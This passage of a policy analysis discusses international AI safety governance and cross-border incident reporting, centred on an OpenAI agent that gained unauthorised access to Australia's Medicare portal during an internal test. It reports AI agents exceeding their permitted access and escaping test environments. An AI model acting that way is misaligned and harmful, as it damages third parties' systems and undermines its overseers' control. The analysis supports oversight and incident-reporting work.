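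| Summit series | Whoever the host invites | Attention from leaders and companies | Weaker language on risk as more governments join |
| UN | 193 member states | Gives every country a seat | Slow, and the US rejects its authority over AI |

Members of a small group can still distrust each other, as the White House showed in September 2026 when it asked companies to withhold new models from UK AISI.

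### Why China and India are outside the Network

China has taken part in all four summits so far, joining in the broad statements of principle but not in the plans for testing. It endorsed the texts at Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi, but not the ministers' agreement on severe risks in Seoul. It was also absent from the testing session at Bletchley Park and from the leaders' agreement in Seoul that led to the Network.

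India was also missing from the testing session and the leaders' agreement, although it joined the ministers in Seoul. Neither India nor China had an obvious institute to represent it when the Network launched in November 2024. India announced one in January 2025, and a group of Chinese research bodies presented itself as China's counterpart the following month. The lack of an institute cannot fully explain their absence, because Australia joined a year before it announced one.

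The members do not appear to have explained their choice publicly. In China's case the likely reason is security, since several members regard it as an adversary in cyberspace. That reason does not fit India. On 15 November 2026 India joined Australia, the UK and seven others in signing an American-led pact to protect AI supply chains (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). If the US trusts India to help protect sensitive technology, it should be able to share a common method for scoring a test. India may prefer to stay out, but the members could find out by inviting it.

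### Should China join the technical work?

The first argument for including China is that its models can be dangerous even when they are less capable than American ones, particularly once anyone can download them. In the joint British and American test, for example, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was behind its American rivals but still completed a simulated attack on a company network.

Supporters of a worldwide body must also show that China's participation would give other countries something they cannot get alone. The timing of the Kimi K3 test supports their case. Foreign testers had only 11 days between the model's release and the planned publication of its weights, and a Chinese institute with earlier access could have warned them sooner.

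The claim that Chinese testers would report honestly is the hardest to defend, because they would answer to a government that wants its companies to succeed. The same is true of US CAISI, although American companies and journalists have more freedom to contradict it. Partners could catch some false reports by repeating the tests after a developer publishes a model's weights, but they could not check a closed model this way.

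Opponents reply that test results can help an attacker. They are right about some results, but much of the Network's work is already public. Chinese engineers can read NIST's drafts and the Network's guidance today, so discussing those documents with them gives little away. The risk depends on what is shared:

- **Safe to share openly:** how to record a test, calculate the uncertainty in a score and check an automatic grader.
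- **Safe to share with care:** a warning that an AI agent has escaped from a test, with the time, the systems affected and the signs by which defenders can recognise it.
- **Too dangerous to share:** questions about weapons, successful jailbreaks, unrepaired software flaws and the prompts that got the most out of a dangerous model.

Some information becomes safer to share widely over time. An explanation of how an agent broke out of its test environment could help others exploit the weakness until engineers fix it. After that, it can help every laboratory build a stronger test environment. Rivals can learn that an ability is achievable even from a bare statement that a model has passed a danger threshold, so governments might share that statement only after the model's release.

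A better objection is that existing members would share less with one another if China joined. British officials would hesitate to describe a flaw in an American model, and American companies might stop giving institutes access to their models. This is a good argument against full membership, but it does not rule out a separate group in which Chinese and Western testers work together on testing methods and warnings.

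Excluding China from writing testing rules also gives it more reason to promote its own, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that a commentary from an outlet affiliated with Chinese state television has already accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology. Working with China on shared methods would give its officials some evidence against that suspicion.

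### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American government has accepted that some exchange with China is worthwhile. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" and Beijing wrote "AI".

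In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports the remark. This was a hope for future talks, but if they go ahead, the United States will discuss with its main rival the same subject that the Network was founded to discuss among partners.

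Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the two countries could use the channel, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and find technical staff to run the channel. He thought existing safety institutes could run it, which would give US CAISI a role its founders did not plan for.

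The experts who spoke to VOA did not expect much more. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the limit of what US-China relations would allow, because China is near enough to the US in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thought the talks were useful for building confidence.

The leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, supports his caution. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi said that AI must remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They could still set up a hotline, but these positions leave little common ground for rules.

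The economist Alicia García Herrero argues that neither the US nor China intends to slow down, and that the rest of the world is "not part of the conversation" (García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*). An American warning about a Chinese agent might reach Australia or Canada through intelligence channels, but the published terms don't require the US to pass it on.

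### Those who have to live with the standards

Governments in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia have complained about this for longer. They object that a few rich countries decide what counts as a safe model, and people elsewhere then use the models in languages and conditions nobody tested.

Kenya's membership of the Network is one test of whether a small group can answer its critics. The multilingual exercise found weak safeguards in Kiswahili that English-only testing would have missed, so including Kenya's languages improved the evidence for everyone.

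Its influence over the rules is harder to see. The Network's guidance of July 2026 follows an American draft, and a single African member cannot represent Nigeria or Egypt. Membership is also much less useful to a government that has no testers to send.

India's summit took the opposite approach by giving far more governments a say, but the resulting document set no standards. The technical work continued in a Network that India did not belong to.

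The objection is therefore strongest when a standard involves a choice between values or interests, as when governments decide how much risk is acceptable. It is weaker for a common way to record a test, which affects users in Lagos and London alike. The best remedy for technical work is probably to fund and train testers in more countries, while decisions about acceptable risk need to include more governments.

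The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, along with the UN's scientific panel. Any member state can take part in the Dialogue, which held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. Participants discuss policy but do not write rules, so a poor country can raise its concerns there but cannot change what a developer does. That summer's meetings also did not bring the US and China closer, judging by the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

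### September 2026: a call and a refusal

The attack on Hugging Face and the developers' own warnings made governments more willing to speak about severe risk again. In mid-September Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, proposed a "technology stability" board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations.

His AI minister, Evan Solomon, began looking for partners. According to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, Solomon said he had convened a meeting with G20 ministers on Friday 18 September to talk about safety, and four days later had spoken to his G7 counterparts about the board. Public accounts do not list who attended the Friday meeting or record any agreement.

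Solomon's version of the board would evaluate AI models before release. That goes well beyond the role of the Financial Stability Board, on which it is based and which leaves the inspection of individual banks to national authorities. The Financial Stability Board's members include China and India, so a close copy would be far more open than the Network, while a board of G7 countries would be another small group of allies.

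It is unclear whether Canada wants to take a leading role internationally. When asked whether it was doing so, Solomon pointed to the country's planned rules for chatbots and to $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's research on safer AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026).

On 21 September Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint statement of 22 leaders. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), opens with recent events. AI systems, the leaders wrote, had got around testing safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". They made three requests:

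1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give all regions access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

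The leaders represent 20 countries and the European Commission. Most are European, but the list also includes Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Of the five governments, Australia, Canada and the EU signed and the United States and the UK did not, the same division as in Paris. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that China and France were also missing. Other leaders can still add their names.

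With about a quarter as many endorsers as in New Delhi, the leaders could write much more bluntly about danger. But their requests are weaker than they first appear. They asked companies for mandatory testing, which only governments can impose. They set no thresholds or dates, and their strongest proposal is only to "explore" an institution. Even so, no earlier summit declaration had mentioned a body that could verify what developers do.

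Trump replied the next day, without naming the statement, by telling the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. This leaves the leaders with an institution that could verify compliance almost everywhere except the United States, which has most of the leading developers.

French President Emmanuel Macron approached the companies directly. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed his Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms for their systems. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA thought the call was too weak. The promise of a shutdown mechanism is specific, though, and an outside evaluator could test whether the mechanism works.

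### Britain's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, also spoke at the UN on 22 September. He promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). He presented Britain as an honest broker in a divided world.

Burnham's precedent was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports him saying that small working groups had drawn up principles that each country then put into practice. Using this approach for AI would combine the two models, because a few governments would write the text and the whole G20 would approve it.

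The comparison with 2008 is more encouraging about procedure than about politics. The United States was then at the centre of the financial crisis and wanted help, and most large economies had failing banks of their own and regulators with authority over them. In 2026 the American president denies that new rules are needed, and most G20 members have no frontier developer to regulate.

On 30 November Burnham named his plan the Manchester Compact and set out four principles. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should benefit the public. He told MPs that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised something close to this, so independent checking may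 be the easiest of the four principles to achieve.

UK AISI's proposed standards are due before the G20 leaders meet in Miami this month. Burnham hopes to conclude the Compact at the Manchester summit, which is on 27–28 November 2027 according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. He has conceded that the world cannot wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

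His first obstacle is the American "Carolina Principles", non-binding guidelines that ask governments to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it. According to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, all the G20 members backed them at a ministerial meeting in North Carolina, a few weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. The leaders are supposed to adopt them in Miami, just before Britain takes over the G20 presidency.

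Australia, Canada and Germany belong to the G20, and their leaders soon afterwards signed the call for an international institution. The two positions are compatible only if that institution advises and verifies but does not regulate. Burnham could use the same distinction by presenting the Compact as a shared method of checking models, with each country free to decide what to do about the results.

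Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that he needs the support of both the United States and China. A Politico analysis relayed by the Greek site Enikos suggests that he will not press the issue in Miami and will begin with private talks. One person familiar with the government's discussions told Politico that Britain needed something almost like the "coalition of the willing", the group of countries that has worked on security guarantees for Ukraine. Such a coalition could act without unanimous support, but it would not include the whole G20.

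### Could the middle powers act without Washington?

A middle power is a country with influence, but not enough to set the terms alone. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that such countries increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. The argument for going ahead without the United States rests on what these countries control, mainly customers, researchers and parts of the chip industry.

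The EU, the UK, Canada and Australia have the most leverage through their markets, which have roughly 590 million people, against about 340 million in the United States. If all four made independent evaluation a condition of sale, few developers could ignore it. But if a developer withdrew its products instead of complying, their hospitals, banks and armies would suffer, and the US government could also retaliate. A rule about sales also wouldn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. Burnham's greatest worry, AI that builds more capable AI, could arise inside a laboratory long before there was anything to sell.

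**Talent** is easier to build up than to use as leverage. Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million in September for LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is trying to build trustworthy AI, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). If he succeeds, the middle powers will have a safer design to offer. However, the sum is small compared with the investments announced at the summits, and researchers are free to leave for California.

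Supply chains could give them the most power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory that AI chips need. But the countries with these companies are not united. The Dutch prime minister signed the September call. Japan and South Korea were not among its first signatories, but in November they signed the American-led supply-chain pact, whose members agreed to protect these technologies together. The UK and Australia also signed it. Countries that have promised to help the United States secure the supply can hardly threaten to withhold technology from it.

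Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada are capable companies, but the most advanced models come from American firms. The middle powers can therefore agree on how to test a model and still be unable to obtain it before release, as UK AISI found in September.

A small group of allies could still usefully report incidents to one another, require the same evidence from any company that wants a government contract, and pool their testers so that a developer deals with one team. Developers would find it easier to admit one joint team than dozens of national ones, and harder to refuse it. Companies might welcome this, although Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, has warned against letting a few Silicon Valley firms set the standard for everyone else.

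Australia and Canada could also start by passing their own laws to require testing of frontier models, which they can do without American consent. Their leaders have called for mandatory testing, but neither country has such a law.

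## When an AI agent causes harm across a border

Even if Australia and Canada required developers to test their models, they would still need reports of harm that had already happened, because tests assess what a model could do. In an incident report, a company or another witness tells the victim or an authority what happened, when, and to which systems. An early warning goes to people the danger has not yet reached. It can be based on an incident elsewhere, a worrying test result or a near miss, which is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

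Testing an AI agent can also cause an incident, as an internal OpenAI evaluation did at Hugging Face in July 2026. A month earlier, in another internal evaluation, one of the company's agents had entered an Australian government system. The Australian incident did little damage, but it is a good case for studying how warnings pass between countries, because the government later released much of the correspondence.

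### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Researchers use the portal to look up aggregate figures. The agent reached public and non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said these included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

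The timeline below relies mainly on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which summarises almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. The account of the 1 September meeting comes from Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian article that relays Guardian Australia's reporting. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports when the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, heard about the breach.

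| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who newly knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent reaches the files | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing past agent runs | OpenAI |
| 1 September | Sam Altman meets Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, and the breach does not come up | Nobody |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | Nobody, because the email goes unnoticed |
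| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff find the email in a daily check | The agency's cybersecurity team |
| 14 September | The team starts checking the claim | Other technology executives at the agency |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and reports it | The ASD |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the centre of government | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute |
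| 24 September | Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announces the breach | The public |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney | |

Ninety-eight days passed between the breach and Albanese's announcement. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice what its agent had done, and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and Albanese made it public about five days later. A duty to report within three days of discovery would have cut nearly four weeks from this delay, but it would not have shortened the first eight weeks, when OpenAI had not looked and so had nothing to report.

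OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The investigation explains the delay in a full report, but not in a short notice. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, conceded at the hearing that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

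The company also wrote to an unsuitable address, a mailbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Kwon said his colleagues had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when he met Marles.

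The Australian government also has yet to explain why its systems failed to detect the breach. Albanese said the investigation would examine this. The review that followed may contain the answer, but the government has published only the review's recommendations.

Its first public account was also too reassuring. In September Marles said that the agent's contact with three other public bodies appeared "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

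### Did any existing channel apply?

The only notice that reached Australia was an email OpenAI sent voluntarily. Albanese said there had been no notification "at all" before 10 September. If he meant notice from anyone, not just OpenAI, then no ally or foreign regulator had warned Australia before that date either.

The Network's founding mission does not include urgent alerts. Australia's institute found out about the weakness several days after Services Australia had confirmed it, and evidently had no earlier warning from its partners.

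**The Five Eyes cyber agencies** were the best placed of the existing channels because they already exchange information about cyber threats. On 22 June, four days after the breach and seven weeks before OpenAI recorded it, they published a joint warning about AI. They wrote in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift* that frontier models would transform attack and defence within months. They also warned, according to the summary in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), that attackers were exploiting newly found weaknesses faster than before.

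The agencies asked organisations to expose fewer systems, fix flaws faster, deal with outdated technology, control access more tightly and rehearse their response to an incident (The Australia Today's *Cyber threats enter new era*). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the call to Canadian organisations two days later. The advice was good for Services Australia, whose Medicare portal was outdated. But the statement was a general warning, issued before anyone had noticed the breach.

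The agencies' leaders also described sharing threat information as critical to their collective security, in the version published by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026). But they can share only what they know, and from August that depended on OpenAI telling one of them. The ASD heard from Services Australia, and it is unclear whether OpenAI told any American agency.

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used a foreign incident to warn people in Australia, publishing an alert about the attack on Hugging Face. It did not know that another OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal five weeks earlier.

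The bilateral agreements between the American, British and Canadian institutes do not include Australia. The renewed UK–Canada partnership lets those two governments share sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels, and Australia could ask for similar terms. Such an agreement would have helped in August only if OpenAI had first told one of the governments.

**The EU's duty to report serious incidents** may not have covered this case, because the agent was for internal use, the affected computer was outside the EU, and Australian ministers called the harm minor. Even if the duty applied, OpenAI would have reported to the EU, not to the Australian government. California's reporting duty has a similar limit, because companies report to the state.

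### What has changed since September

OpenAI changed its procedures first. Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during training tests and will notify victims before it fully understands what happened. He said this had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI is also checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia.

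On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post that quotes several of them, shows that the most important are still tentative:

- The government should "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, including cases in which an agent misbehaves without causing a cyber incident.
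- It should explore ways to encourage reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers who come forward.
- It should consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm.

The review therefore created no reporting duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. Albanese went further than the review by announcing a new AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. The government is considering six duties for developers, including reporting incidents quickly and having models independently evaluated. Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026) reports that the Australian institute would give the regulator technical advice and that the government wants to work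 more closely with international partners.

In September, Australian assistant minister Andrew Charlton said the government would introduce its bill by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. By November, the government planned to introduce it in 2027 instead. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

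Other governments have mostly stated aims. Albanese was among the 22 leaders who called on 21 September for control of frontier models and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. His office had learned of the Medicare breach about two days earlier, and the public did not yet know. In Britain, Andy Burnham made reporting risks and incidents one of the four principles of his Manchester Compact. The United States has agreed to set up an incident channel with China but has not announced a similar one for all five governments.

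### The case for a shared channel

When an agent breaks into a foreign system, its developer may have evidence of the break-in before the victim notices. Services Australia noticed nothing for twelve weeks, while OpenAI had records of what its agent had done. OpenAI's choice of mailbox suggests that a developer in California will not know the right office to contact in every country. A shared channel would give developers one address, staffed day and night, and its staff would pass each report to the affected government within hours.

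Countries that were not affected would also benefit from a quick warning. If an agent has found a way into an old statistics portal in Canberra, officials in Ottawa and London will want to check theirs. Tony Burke, the Australian home affairs minister, said the time between when a weakness is detected and when it is exploited had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours (HeadTopics). If that is roughly right, an email that waits 36 hours for a daily check can be read too late.

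The New South Wales government got its warning in 48 hours without any new channel, but OpenAI had just caused a national scandal in Australia and was about to face a parliamentary inquiry. A company under less pressure might be slower, and a government that has never dealt with that company might not know whom to call.

The channel should not replace direct notice to the victim. If every report went through Washington first, American officials could delay it, as they delayed British access to new models in September. The channel would also need an unclassified part for the EU, which is outside the Five Eyes.

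### Objections

**Commercial secrecy** is the developers' most obvious concern. An incident report can reveal that a company has an unreleased model, what it can do and how poorly the company controlled it. Customers and investors may react badly, and regulators could use the report as evidence. But the first notice can be short. In its email, OpenAI said which kinds of files the agent had read, offered further evidence and called the agent only "an OpenAI model". A useful warning to other governments would need little more than that.

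Fear of punishment is harder to deal with. The Australian review calls for developers to have protection similar to the country's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what officials may do with information that companies share about cyber incidents. It also calls on the government to consider criminal penalties. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, supports criminal liability for the people in charge of AI companies because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy firms enough.

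The two aims can conflict, because an executive who fears prosecution has a reason not to report. A duty that begins only when a company discovers an incident also rewards companies that don't search their records. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it reviewed billions of agent runs after the attack on Hugging Face. A good law would therefore require developers to monitor their agents and protect those that report promptly, but not those that hide an incident or fail to look for one.

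Intelligence agencies have good reason to restrict the details of an unrepaired flaw, but if they classify the whole report, the technicians who run the vulnerable system may not be allowed to read it. The governments could send full details to the victim and the agencies helping it, and send everyone else an alert without those details until engineers have fixed the flaw.

Duplicate reporting is already a burden. A developer may have to report the same incident to the EU and California, to New York as well from January 2027, and perhaps later to Australia. Each authority can set its own deadline and define an incident differently, and the staff who fill in the forms may also be the people trying to contain the damage. Companies' objection to this is reasonable, but it is a better argument for a common form than for having no channel. The five governments could accept the same first notice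 and still disagree about which incidents are serious enough to require one.

A low threshold could also give officials too many reports of harmless events. Near misses reveal a weakness before it causes damage, but developers run so many tests that daily reports of every odd result would be useless. The five could start with reports of confirmed, unauthorised access to an outside system, which is fairly easy to recognise, and collect near misses in a monthly summary.

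They could also test the arrangement before any parliament passes a law. A developer could send a mock report about a breach in another country, and officials could time how long the report takes to reach someone who can act on it.
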